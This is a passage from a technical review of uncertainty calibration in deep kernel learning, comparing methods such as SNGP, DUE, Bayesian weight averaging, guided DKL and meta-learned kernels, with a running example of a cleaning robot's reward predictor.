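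Liu and colleagues argue that the upper bound reduces this problem by making features less sensitive to meaningless changes in pixels. That works for faint noise, but not for larger changes such as a new carpet. Charpentier and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they trained DUE on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on coloured ones. The constraint lowered accuracy on the coloured digits, and they suggest that this was because it forced the network to encode colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit.

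For reward prediction, it may be better to measure distance between features from a large pretrained network than between raw recordings, and to apply the constraint only to the layers trained on top. Charpentier and colleagues' results give this some support. When they trained DUE on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, starting from a network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection raised its score for detecting unfamiliar images from 80 to 90 out of 100 and its accuracy from 72% to 82%. The constraint had no clear benefit for detection on CIFAR-100, although it helped on simpler datasets.

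### Whether the constraint explains the gains

The image tests described earlier mostly suggested that the benefit came from residual connections rather than spectral normalisation. SNGP's own image ablations suggest the same. In 2020, spectral normalisation appeared to lower the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 0.029 to 0.018, but when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022, the error was 0.017 with or without it. The AUROC on house numbers was 0.960 with spectral normalisation and 0.964 without.

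Results on text were different. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to identify which of 150 services a user wanted, and tested whether it could detect requests that fitted none of them. Adding spectral normalisation to the GP version raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and cut the calibration error from 0.075 to 0.014. BERT already has residual connections, so these can't explain the difference. A reward predictor that uses an agent's text logs might therefore gain more from the constraint than one that uses video, though these studies tested neither.

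*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) avoids the constraint by using an earlier layer of a trained classifier, where the features have not yet collapsed. The method measures the share of each layer's feature variation that lies within classes and discards layers where it is below 20%. It then fits a probabilistic model to the remaining layer whose features best separate the classes. This matched or beat methods that retrain with spectral normalisation, and it worked on a VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Numerical rewards have no classes, so a reward predictor would need another way to choose the layer.

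Researchers still use constrained deep kernels. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one with two hidden layers of 32 units to guide an agent's exploration, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* extends the approach to many outputs.

### Error ranking under gradual shift

Recognising an unfamiliar input is different from knowing whether the prediction for it is wrong. A robot may clean a strange room perfectly well, and the predictor may score it correctly. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* tested this second ability by gradually corrupting images with noise, blur and similar effects, and by changing the time of day and the weather in a driving simulator. The AUROC here measures how well uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones:

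| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Feature density (Mukhoti and colleagues) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

SNGP did better than an ordinary network on the corrupted photographs but not as well as dropout or an ensemble. On the driving scenes, SNGP and the ordinary network were practically tied, although the paper describes SNGP as consistently better. Feature density, which was good at spotting house numbers, was worse than guessing on the driving scenes. It measures only how unusual the features are, while SNGP's uncertainty comes from its predictions.

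The study left out DUE on the assumption that its results would be similar to SNGP's. This is reasonable, since both methods put a GP on constrained features, but the study did not test it.

A stronger constraint also didn't reliably help. When the study varied the constraint's strength on rotated digits, only a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input clearly benefited. DUQ tended to rank errors worse when its gradient penalty was stronger (a correlation of −0.83). The study suggests that this is because plain distance between images means little.

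The constraint also doesn't remove one source of overconfidence. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out that SNGP, DUE and similar methods don't represent disagreement between networks that fit the data equally well. Like ordinary DKL, these methods keep only one set of network weights.

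## Averaging over network weights

One way to represent the uncertainty that a single set of weights leaves out is to keep many settings of the weights and widen the error bar where their predictions disagree. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior p(w) on the weights and gives each setting a probability that depends on how well it explains the scores:

p(w | y) ∝ p(y | w) p(w)

Here p(y | w) is the marginal likelihood that DKL maximises. Averaging it over the weights adds the missing penalty for the number of kernels available. Maximisation would select an extractor even if it fits the scores only when half a million weights take very particular values, but such an extractor contributes little to the average because those values have very low prior probability.

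### The predictive mixture

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network, so a modeller approximates it with S sampled weight settings. For sample s, the usual GP formulas give a mean mₛ and a variance vₛ for the new episode. The prediction is an equal mixture of these S Gaussians, with mean m̄, the average of the mₛ, and

variance = (1/S) Σ vₛ + (1/S) Σ (mₛ − m̄)²

The first term is the average GP variance, and the second is the disagreement between the means. The modeller has to average the predictions rather than the weights. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its output, but averaging the weights of two copies whose units are in different orders would probably give a useless network.

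The vase episode shows what this can do. Some samples might merge it with the well-cleaned rooms, while others that fit the scores equally well keep it far from every labeled episode. In the four-episode example, a merging sample predicts 0.995 with a variance of 0.0025, and the other kind predicts 0 with a variance of 0.4975. The last column gives the negative log probability of the expert's score of −1, with scoring noise included:

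| Samples that merge | Mean | Average GP variance | Disagreement | Standard deviation | Negative log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.05 | 266 |
| 99% | 0.985 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.13 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 0.896 | 0.052 | 0.089 | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0.498 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.71 | 2.3 |

If one sampled extractor in a hundred keeps the vase episode apart, the loss falls from 266 to 6.2. The standard deviation is still far too small, at a fifteenth of the error. But it is more than twice that of a familiar clean room, which may be enough to flag the episode for deferral. However, a modeller who keeps only 50 samples would miss this kind of extractor about 60% of the time.

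### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Langevin dynamics

Ober and colleagues tested this idea on the toy problem where ordinary DKL had fitted a jagged curve. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current weights as a ball rolling over it. Each iteration gives the ball a random push, follows it for a number of gradient steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule designed to make the samples match the posterior. They sampled the GP's settings along with the weights and gave each weight a prior variance of 1. They discarded the first 10,000 iterations and kept every tenth of the next 1,000.

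The jagged fit disappeared. The error bars stayed narrow on the data, and outside the data they were even wider than a plain GP's. There was also no overfitting on the subsampled version, where ordinary DKL had done worst. The network has about 5,350 weights and biases for 200 points, so this is good evidence that the overfitting comes from picking one setting of the weights, not just from having so many. But the evidence comes from plots of one small problem, and the wider error bars may be too cautious, since Ober and colleagues treat the plain GP's kernel as the ground truth for that problem.

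HMC takes much more compute than ordinary training. With 20 gradient steps per iteration, this run needed about 220,000 gradients, compared with 10,000 for ordinary training, and each one uses the whole dataset. That rules out HMC for large image collections. But a full gradient takes very little compute with thirty scored episodes and a small network on ready-made features, so HMC may be more practical for reward prediction than for the usual benchmarks.

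For images, Ober and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This is minibatch training with Gaussian noise added to every step, so that the weights wander around the posterior instead of settling at one point. They started from trained networks, ran 100 passes over the data, and then saved the weights on every second pass for another 100, which gave 50 samples. The table compares these with the single-setting models at the same batch size:

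| Measure | Network, one setting | Network, SGLD | DKL, one setting | DKL, SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: test RMSE | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Faces: test log likelihood | −48.73 | 0.39 | −4.74 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 79% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10: test log likelihood | −2.05 | −1.89 | −1.13 | −1.11 |
| CIFAR-10: on misclassified images | −8.87 | −8.78 | −5.24 | −4.94 |
| CIFAR-10: calibration error | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

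(The single-setting DKL model is the fine-tuned one.)

On the faces, averaging removed the severe overconfidence of both models. With averaging, the GP made no detectable difference, since the gap between 0.42 and 0.39 is no larger than the standard errors. A model with an RMSE of 0.16 and the same, correctly sized error bar on every face would score about 0.41. The results show that the error bars were about the right size overall, but don't show whether they were wider on the harder faces. Ober and colleagues don't explain why averaging more than halved the RMSE.

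The CIFAR-10 results are nearly the opposite. On a typical misclassified image, the averaged DKL model gave the correct class a probability of about 1 in 140, against 1 in 6,500 for the averaged network. Most of that advantage came from the GP, since DKL with a single setting of the weights gave 1 in 190. Ober and colleagues conclude that a fully Bayesian approach can prevent overfitting. The results on the toy problem and the faces support this much better than those on CIFAR-10. They didn't expect SGLD to be as accurate as HMC, and since every run began at a trained network, the 50 samples may all have stayed close to one solution.

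SGLD adds little computation to training, but afterwards it requires storing 50 networks and running each of them on every unscored episode. If only a few small layers vary on top of a frozen network, the frozen part has to run just once per episode.

### Dropout at prediction time

Monte Carlo dropout gets its samples from one trained network by leaving dropout on at prediction time, so each pass through the network is a different sample. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) justifies this by proving that dropout before every weight layer amounts to approximate inference in a deep GP, in which the output of one GP is the input to the next. (With an exact GP on top, the same units have to be off for the labeled episodes and the new one in each pass. Otherwise the kernel would compare features from two different networks.)

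In *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018) tested existing combinations of image networks and GPs on CIFAR-100 and found that SV-DKL was overconfident and GPDNN was underconfident. They then built a model whose GP uses random features, much as SNGP's does, and applied dropout at a rate of 0.5 to both the network's filters and the GP's output weights. This model beat the earlier combinations on accuracy, calibration and test log likelihood.

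But an ordinary network with the same dropout did about as well, and the GP gave only marginal gains in some settings. Adding dropout to GPDNN's network also improved its calibration. Dropout therefore seems to explain most of the improvement. The GP mattered more in the Langevin experiment on CIFAR-10, possibly because SGLD began from networks that had already overfitted, while dropout was active throughout training and so limited overfitting from the start.

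Tran and colleagues also trained models on handwritten digits and tested them on images of the letters A to J. Both dropout models were suitably uncertain about the letters. A network whose confidence they had corrected on validation data still gave many confident predictions, especially when it was deep, and so did a deep GPDNN. The dropout models' uncertainty is encouraging for unfamiliar episodes, but the spread of their predictions depends partly on the dropout rate, which the modeller chose in advance.

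### Probabilistic embeddings for small datasets

Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Kernels with Probabilistic Embeddings for Small-Data Learning*, worked closer to the scale of reward prediction, with 50 to 500 labels. They keep ten settings of the weights, so each example becomes a cloud of ten points in a two-dimensional feature space. The kernel between two examples is the average over all hundred pairs of points:

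K(x, x′) = (1/100) Σₛ Σₜ k(gₛ(x), gₜ(x′))

A single GP then uses this averaged kernel. On all six UCI datasets that Mallick and colleagues tested, the method had a lower RMSE than its counterpart with fixed weights (two of these comparisons also used unlabeled data). A plain GP was slightly more accurate than the method on one dataset with 18 inputs, but clearly less accurate on the others, including one with 384 inputs. The researchers also report a better test log likelihood for the method than for DKL or the plain GP on every dataset. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deep Probabilistic Kernels for Sample-Efficient Learning* (2019), they found that the predicted variance closely tracked the actual error on the 384-input dataset with 100 labels.

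These are some of the best results for a learned kernel with so few labels. Mallick and colleagues choose the ten settings jointly to maximise the marginal likelihood, so the method doesn't average over a posterior. The prior only supplies the starting weights, and the update rule has no term that pushes the settings apart, so all ten could end up making the same mistake.

The formula for the averaged kernel also implies that strong disagreement between the networks on an unfamiliar input makes the error bar narrower. If all ten networks put an episode at the same point, its kernel value with itself is 1. If they scatter it over ten widely separated points, only ten of the hundred pairs coincide and the value falls to 0.1. The prior standard deviation then shrinks to about a third of its usual size. Averaging the predictions instead would have left the error bar at full width. Held-out examples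 from the same datasets wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem.

### Variational posteriors over the extractor

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The modeller picks a family of distributions q(w) over the weights and maximises an ELBO that penalises the divergence between q(w) and the prior. In ordinary DKL, the ELBO has no such term for the network weights, so training can move them anywhere without a penalty.

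The usual family gives every weight an independent Gaussian, which doubles the number of parameters and ignores correlations. Ober illustrates the problem with a linear model of only twelve weights, where a Gaussian with full covariance recovered the correct prior standard deviation of 0.155, while independent Gaussians led to 0.092. In a deep network, the weights in later layers that fit the labels depend on the features from earlier layers, so ignoring correlations between layers is a serious omission.

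Ober's alternative passes a small set of learned, artificial inputs through the network. At each layer, it fits a Bayesian linear regression from these inputs' current features to learned targets, which gives a distribution over that layer's weights. This distribution therefore adapts to the weights of the earlier layers. The method reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, close to the 88% that Ober cites for a sampling method with augmentation. Ober applied it to Bayesian neural networks and deep GPs, so its effect on DKL's error bars is still unknown.

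### A case where dropout didn't help

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that adding Monte Carlo dropout to a deep kernel that predicts the effects of an agent's actions brought no further improvement. It suggests that the inducing points had already prevented overconfidence, and leaves the question to future work.

The study's one-dimensional example with 100 data points gives this some support, since a deep kernel with 20 inducing points had better uncertainty there than an exact one. But inducing points are not generally enough. Ober and colleagues used 1,000 of them for 20,000 faces, and their models with a single setting of the weights were still badly overconfident. The exploration model also had a small network, a bi-Lipschitz constraint and dropout during training, any of which might have left little for averaging to improve. The study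 gives no scores with and without dropout and doesn't vary these ingredients separately, so their effects can't be separated. With thirty labels, a modeller would normally use the exact GP, and the inducing-point explanation wouldn't apply.

### The prior and shared collapse

Averaging widens the error bar on the vase episode only if the sampled extractors assign it different features from a clean room's, or at least different features from one another. Consider an extractor with a single feature, w₁ × cleanliness + w₂ × breakage, and labeled episodes that all have a breakage of 0. The scores then contain no information about w₂, so its posterior is the same as its prior, and averaging draws w₂ from that prior. Training with even slight weight decay instead drives w₂ to 0, which gives the vase episode the same feature value as an equally clean room.

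The next table gives the prediction for an episode with a breakage of 1, when the expert has scored one equally clean room. The centred reward is 1, as in the first example, with a signal variance and length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01:

| Prior standard deviation of w₂ | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Best single setting (w₂ = 0) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
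| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The prior therefore almost entirely determines this error bar, and a narrow prior leaves the model nearly as overconfident as before. Only the ratio of w₂ to the length scale matters, so the modeller needs a sensible prior on both. Averaging widens the error bar for an unfamiliar carpet colour in the same way, because the modeller still can't tell from the scores which difference matters.

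If the labeled episodes include both slow and fast cleaning and the two get the same score, the marginal likelihood favours extractors that ignore speed. In the earlier example with two groups of fifteen episodes, merging each group raises the log marginal likelihood by 102 nats, which multiplies the marginal likelihood by about 10⁴⁴. Unless the prior makes such extractors almost impossibly rare, nearly every sample will merge each group. This is right if speed doesn't affect the reward, but the samples will also agree if the expert hasn't yet scored an episode where speed did harm.

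Samples can also have the same collapse because they share part of the network. If a frozen video network gives the same features to a room with a broken vase and a room without one, no choice of weights in the later layers can give the rooms different scores. All 50 samples will then predict a good score for both rooms, each with a narrow error bar.

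## Training the features on held-out predictions

A modeller can also keep a single set of weights and change the training objective. The modeller splits the scored episodes into two parts, has the GP predict the scores in one part from those in the other, and adjusts the features to improve these predictions. The network can still overfit, because training adjusts its weights to fit the same scores that are held out from the GP.

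### The conditional marginal likelihood

The ordinary marginal likelihood already consists of such predictions. By the chain rule of probability,

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The log marginal likelihood is a sum of terms, each the log probability of one label given the labels before it. Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every choice of how many labels to hold out and which ones. That average gives predictions made from one or two labels, or from none, as much weight as predictions made from nearly all the data.

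Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, proposed dropping the first m − 1 terms. What remains is the conditional marginal likelihood:

log p(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) = Σᵢ₌ₘⁿ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

For a GP, the conditional log marginal likelihood is easy to compute as the log marginal likelihood of all n scores minus that of the first m − 1. Unlike the full log marginal likelihood, it depends on the order of the episodes, so with a small dataset the modeller should average it over several random orders.

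Dropping the early terms helps a model that starts out vague but learns quickly. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a sum of nine sine and cosine pairs, and compared a model with all nine pairs to one with only three. The larger model predicted better once trained on about 50 points. The full log marginal likelihood still favoured the smaller model, by 53.8 to 28.9, and would have until the dataset reached 297 points. The log marginal likelihood conditioned on 85 of the points favoured the larger model, by 28.9 to 11.45.

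That fixes underfitting, but Lotfi and colleagues state that it doesn't fix overfitting, because training still picks one setting of the hyperparameters (which in DKL include the network's weights) without accounting for the uncertainty about them.

Training on held-out predictions does little to prevent overfitting, as the four-episode example shows. With rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, merging the equal pairs raised the full log marginal likelihood by 5.30 nats, or about 1.3 per score. Suppose instead that the GP predicts one held-out score from the other three, with the same signal variances and noise ratio. If the features are unrelated, the GP predicts the average reward, and the held-out score has a log probability of −1.42. If the network has merged the equal pairs, the held-out episode lies exactly on a labeled episode with the same score, and its log probability is 1.38. Merging gains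 2.80 nats per held-out score, about twice as much as before, because the held-out objective drops the terms in which merging didn't help. As with the full marginal likelihood, a sufficiently flexible network can achieve this gain for almost any set of scores.

### Lotfi and colleagues' deep-kernel experiment

Lotfi and colleagues trained deep kernels on random subsets of 100 to 700 labels from UCI regression datasets. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units and produced two features. They compared the full marginal likelihood with the conditional marginal likelihood, which used 90% of the labels to predict the remaining 10%.

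With few labels, the conditional version had lower test RMSE, but the gap closed as the number of labels grew. The paper plots test log likelihoods for one small training size, which it gives as 100 labels in one place and 300 in another. At that size, the conditional version had better test log likelihoods on every dataset. Conditioning on a larger share of the labels generally helped slightly. Wilson and colleagues cite these results to support their recommendation of the conditional objective.

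The plots rescale each dataset's results, so they show which objective did better but not whether the error bars were accurate. Lotfi and colleagues also applied the objective to deep kernels trained across many tasks, with mixed results. When the models estimated head pose for people they hadn't seen, the mean squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.066, but the reported uncertainty on the second figure is 0.08. When the models had to recognise handwritten characters from a new dataset, the conditional objective did better with two of the three kernels, and the best models under each objective were practically tied at 76.0% accuracy.

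### The GP of an infinitely wide network

Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya (2023), in *Guided Deep Kernel Learning*, combine held-out prediction with a second GP that learns no features. This second GP comes from a neural network with random weights. As the layers of such a network become wider, the distribution over the functions it computes approaches a GP, and the kernel of that GP can be calculated one layer at a time:

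k₁(x, x′) = b² + a² (x · x′) / d

kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = b² + a² E[φ(f(x)) φ(f(x′))]

Here d is the number of inputs, φ is the network's activation function, and a² and b² are the variances of the random weights and biases. The expectation is over functions f drawn from a GP with the previous layer's kernel. This expectation has an exact formula for common activation functions such as ReLU.

The calculation averages over all the random weights, so none are left to train. The modeller sets only a few numbers, such as a, b, the noise and the overall scale. Matching scores can't make two episodes more similar under this GP's kernel. The GP also can't learn what the expert cares about, and Achituve and colleagues note that it often predicts worse than a trained network. A fixed kernel of this kind did best in Li and colleagues' searches with very many inputs, but *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch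 Active Learning for Regression* (2022) reports that such a kernel performed badly when used to help choose which examples to label.

### Guided deep kernel learning

Achituve and colleagues use the infinite-width GP as a guide during training. Take one held-out episode with score y. Let q be the deep kernel's prediction of its reward f, and p the guide's prediction, both made from the same labeled episodes. The loss is

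E_q[−log p(y | f)] + β KL(q ‖ p)

The first term penalises a wrong prediction, and the second penalises disagreement with the guide. If q has mean μ_q and variance v_q, p has mean μ_p and variance v_p, and the noise variance is σ², the two terms are

E_q[−log p(y | f)] = ½ log(2πσ²) + [(y − μ_q)² + v_q] / 2σ²

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ log(v_p / v_q) + [v_q + (μ_q − μ_p)²] / 2v_p − ½

A very large β makes the deep kernel copy the guide, and a β of 0 removes the guide altogether. Training goes as follows:

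1. Compute the guide's kernel for all pairs of labeled episodes, and fit its noise and scale.
2. Split the labeled episodes at random into two halves.
3. Use the first half to predict each episode in the second, once with the deep kernel and once with the guide.
4. Average the loss over the second half and update the deep kernel by its gradient.
5. Return to step 2 with a new random split.

Drawing a new split each time worked better than reusing the same one. For a new episode, the deep kernel uses all the labels and the ordinary GP formulas, so it no longer needs the guide.

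At β = 1, the loss is lowest when the deep kernel's prediction equals the one the guide would make if it were also given the held-out score. Setting the derivative with respect to v_q to zero gives the variance of that ideal prediction:

1/v_q = 1/v_p + 1/(βσ²)

This target doesn't depend on how wrong the deep kernel's mean is, and at β = 1 it never exceeds the noise variance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Where the guide's standard deviation is 0.1, the target standard deviation is 0.07, and where the guide's is 1, the target is only 0.10. The targets keep the guide's ordering, which is what matters for choosing episodes to check, but lose most of the difference in size. Raising β to 10 restores some of it, with targets of 0.10 and 0.30.

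Achituve and colleagues show that the loss is a variational bound, which helps explain why it resists overfitting. At β = 1, the loss can't fall below the guide's negative log probability for the held-out score, whatever the network does. In ordinary DKL, the network can raise the marginal likelihood without limit by merging equally scored episodes while the noise shrinks. Merging can't lower the guided loss without limit, because the floor depends on the guide, which can't merge episodes.

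The floor limits the gain from merging but doesn't rule it out. In the four-episode example, suppose the guide treats the episodes as unrelated and has the same signal variance and noise as the merged deep kernel. The deep kernel predicts a held-out score of 1 from the one other episode at the same point, so its mean is 0.99 and its variance is 0.0049. The guide would predict the same mean and variance if given the held-out score itself, so the merged features achieve the lowest possible loss. Merging larger groups raises the loss above this minimum, because more labels at one point push the variance below the target.

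### Results with 50 labels and more

The table shows test log likelihoods from *Guided Deep Kernel Learning*. They are in each dataset's original units, so they aren't comparable with the earlier results on standardised labels. Buzz measures social media activity, and the CTSlice task is to predict the position of a scan along a patient's body.

| Dataset | Labels | Ordinary DKL | Plain GP | Infinite-width GP | Guided DKL |
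|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzz | 50 | −421 | −1.61 | −1.29 | −1.23 |
| Buzz | 100 | −336 | −1.36 | −1.18 | −1.14 |
| CTSlice | 50 | −283 | −4.53 | −3.94 | −3.92 |
| CTSlice | 100 | −518 | −4.52 | −3.75 | −3.64 |
| Boston | about 460 | −553 | −2.39 | −2.49 | −2.47 |
| Energy | about 690 | −3.59 | −0.51 | −1.07 | −0.31 |
| Concrete | about 930 | −3.89 | −2.90 | −3.15 | −2.92 |

Ordinary DKL failed badly on the smallest datasets, as it did on Boston in Ober and colleagues' full-batch experiment. Guided DKL removed the extreme overconfidence on every dataset.

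With 50 labels, however, guided DKL's log likelihood was within one standard deviation of the guide's on both datasets. Most of the improvement in the error bars therefore seems to come from the infinite-width GP, which a modeller could use by itself. The learned features helped more with accuracy. On Buzz, they reduced the RMSE from 1.06 to 0.86 with 50 labels. On CTSlice, they reduced it from 12.4 to 11.7 with 50 labels and from 6.3 to 4.9 with 800. The plain GP remained competitive on some datasets, and on Buzz it had a better log likelihood than guided DKL with 400 or more labels.

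Guided DKL needed more labels for images. With 50 labeled photographs from CIFAR-10, its log likelihood was −2.29, about the same as the −2.30 from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Ordinary DKL scored −2.61 and DUE, which has a distance-preserving constraint, scored −2.64, so both did worse than that uniform guess. With 100 photographs, guided DKL improved to −2.08 and the other two got slightly worse.

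These test sets all resemble the training data. Guided training compares the deep kernel with the guide only on labeled episodes, and none of the cleaning robot's labeled episodes contains a broken vase. The infinite-width GP might well give the vase episode a wide error bar, depending on how much the breakage changes the recording, but the loss doesn't train the deep kernel to do the same.

### Overfitting with a purely predictive objective

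Achituve and colleagues also trained the deep kernel without the guide, to maximise the log probability of each held-out score. They compared this with training it only to copy the guide, and with the combined loss:

| Dataset | Ordinary DKL | Held-out prediction only | Copying the guide only | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −553 | −499 | −2.51 | −2.49 |
| Energy | −3.59 | −1.78 | −1.23 | −0.50 |
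| Concrete | −3.89 | −6.72 | −3.03 | −2.93 |

(The combined results differ slightly from those in the previous table, most of all on Energy.)

Training on held-out prediction alone produced a model about as overconfident as ordinary DKL on Boston, less overconfident on Energy and more so on Concrete. Its mean predictions were good, with a lower RMSE than the combined loss on Energy and Concrete, so the problem was in the error bars. Random splits didn't prevent this overconfidence. Over thousands of steps, every label is a target many times, and the network can learn to place each episode near others with the same score.

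This seems to conflict with the gains that Lotfi and colleagues report from a very similar objective, partly because they measured something different. They showed that the conditional objective beats the full marginal likelihood, but a model trained with it can still be badly overconfident. On Energy, for example, training on held-out predictions halved the loss of ordinary DKL but still did much worse than a plain GP.

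The networks also differed in size. On a dataset with 13 inputs, such as Boston, Lotfi and colleagues' network has about 3,400 weights and biases and produces two features. Achituve and colleagues' network has about 23,600 and produces twenty, which gives it far more freedom to arrange episodes by score. Lotfi and colleagues also conditioned on 90% of the labels instead of about half, and scored the held-out labels jointly instead of one at a time. Any of these differences could matter, and neither paper tests them separately.

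Lotfi and colleagues attribute their gains to less underfitting, and point out that the gains were largest on the smallest datasets, as they had predicted. But overfitting is also worst on small datasets, so less overfitting could also explain this pattern. Either way, the conditional objective is a reasonable replacement for the full one in a small network, but it needs something else, such as a noise floor or a guide, to keep the error bars calibrated.

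### Learning features across related tasks

The scores would be properly held out if the features were fixed before anyone collected them. This is possible when related tasks already have labels. Chen and colleagues' version, adaptive deep kernel fitting, shares the network weights w across all tasks and fits the kernel settings θ (length scale, signal variance and noise) separately for each task.

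The method divides each task's labels into a support set and a query set. In an inner step, it fits θ to the support set by maximising the ordinary marginal likelihood. In an outer step, it changes w to raise the log probability of the query labels given the support labels, averaged over many tasks. This log probability is again the conditional marginal likelihood.

A change in w affects the query loss L in two ways, directly and by changing the best θ:

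dL/dw = ∂L/∂w + (∂L/∂θ)(dθ/dw), where dθ/dw = −H⁻¹P

H contains the second derivatives of the inner loss with respect to θ, and P contains its mixed derivatives with respect to θ and w. The formula comes from the implicit function theorem. The gradient of the inner loss with respect to θ is zero at the best θ, so when w changes, θ has to change to keep it at zero. With three kernel settings, H is a 3 × 3 matrix, so inverting it takes almost no time.

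For a new task, the network stays fixed and the labels determine only θ, so half a million weights can no longer be adjusted to rearrange thirty episodes by score. Ordinary DKL is the special case that fits every parameter to each task separately. Deep kernel transfer, an earlier method, is the opposite case. It shares every parameter across tasks and so assumes they all have the same noise and length scale.

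### Molecular results by number of labels

Chen and colleagues trained on 4,938 tasks from a benchmark of molecules and proteins, then tested on the 111 regression tasks on which ordinary DKL had ranked behind a plain GP. The table gives mean ranks among eight methods, where lower is better:

| Labels per task | Adaptive fitting | Deep kernel transfer | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
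| 16 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 2.29 | 0.00004 |
| 128 | 1.74 | 2.32 | 0.00007 |
| 256 | 1.36 | 2.43 | 0.000001 |

Most of the improvement over the plain GP came from sharing the features. With 16 labels, both methods ranked well ahead of the plain GP, and fitting the kernel settings to each task had no clear benefit until there were 64 labels. Refitting the settings of an already trained deep kernel transfer model didn't help, so the features have to be trained to work with refitted settings.

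The gain depended on how closely the new task resembled the training tasks. With 64 labels, adaptive fitting explained 34% of the variance in the test labels on average, and the plain GP explained 18%. For kinases, the enzyme family with the most training tasks, the figures were 36% and 16%. They were 31% and 27% for the 19 hydrolase tasks, and 12% and 10% for the six oxidoreductase tasks.

A separate benchmark suggests that a few training tasks can be enough if they contain many labels. These were classification tasks with 20 labels each. On Tox21, with nine training tasks and about 8,000 molecules, adaptive fitting had an AUROC of 0.824, slightly above the best competitor without pretraining. On SIDER, with 21 training tasks but only about 1,400 molecules, it scored 0.677, below the best such competitor's 0.747.

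Chen and colleagues measured the error bars only on four datasets from outside the benchmark, by fitting a GP to the learned features with 32 or 64 labels. The table compares the average loss, in negative log likelihood, with that of a GP on standard chemical fingerprints:

| Dataset | Fingerprints | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular docking | 1.138 | 1.137 |
| Antibiotics | 1.669 | 1.496 |
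| Antivirals | 4.601 | 4.781 |
| Solar-cell materials | 1.091 | 0.996 |

The learned features were better than chemists' hand-designed fingerprints on two datasets, tied on one and worse on one. Training on a few thousand related tasks therefore gave a modest improvement. Recordings of robots have no equivalent of those fingerprints, so learned features might have a larger advantage there.

### Costs for a reward predictor

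None of these methods needs much computing time with a few dozen scores. For 50 images, computing the guide's kernel once took about five seconds, and each step of guided training then took 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.06 for ordinary DKL. The guide's design matters little. When Achituve and colleagues replaced the guide with a much shallower network, the accuracy of guided DKL hardly changed.

The main drawback of training on held-out predictions is that it leaves fewer labels to condition on. With thirty scored episodes, guided training predicts fifteen scores from the other fifteen at each step, so it shapes the features for a smaller dataset than the final model will use. The conditional marginal likelihood with a 90% cutoff conditions on 27 scores, which is closer to the full thirty, but leaves only three to predict. The result then varies a great deal with the choice of those three,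 so the modeller has to average over many random orders. Guided training also needs inputs on which an infinite-width kernel makes sense, which for an hour of video probably means the output of a pretrained network.

Adaptive fitting takes very little computation for each new task because it fits only a few numbers, but somebody must have scored the earlier tasks. In reward prediction, the earlier tasks could be other chores that experts have scored for the same robot, or other programs that ran in the same software. Each expert's scores for one chore could also count as a separate task, because each set of scores would get its own noise level and scale.

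Related tasks could also supply the missing information about the vase. Suppose experts gave the robot lower scores for breaking a plate while washing up, or a glass while laying the table. Features that don't represent breakages would predict those scores badly, so the outer step would favour features that do. Even if a new cleaning task then began with thirty scores, none involving a breakage, the features would place the vase episode away from the labeled ones, and it would get a wide error bar. If breakages never affected a score in any earlier task, the features could still leave them out.

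Whether this works in practice is unknown. Chen and colleagues tested only on molecules, and *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* notes that training on many tasks doesn't reliably prevent feature collapse by itself. Limited data is another obstacle. A team with nine earlier chores and thirty scores for each has 270 scored episodes, far fewer than even the 1,400 molecules with which adaptive fitting performed worse than competing methods.

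## Training on unlabeled episodes by reducing their predicted variance

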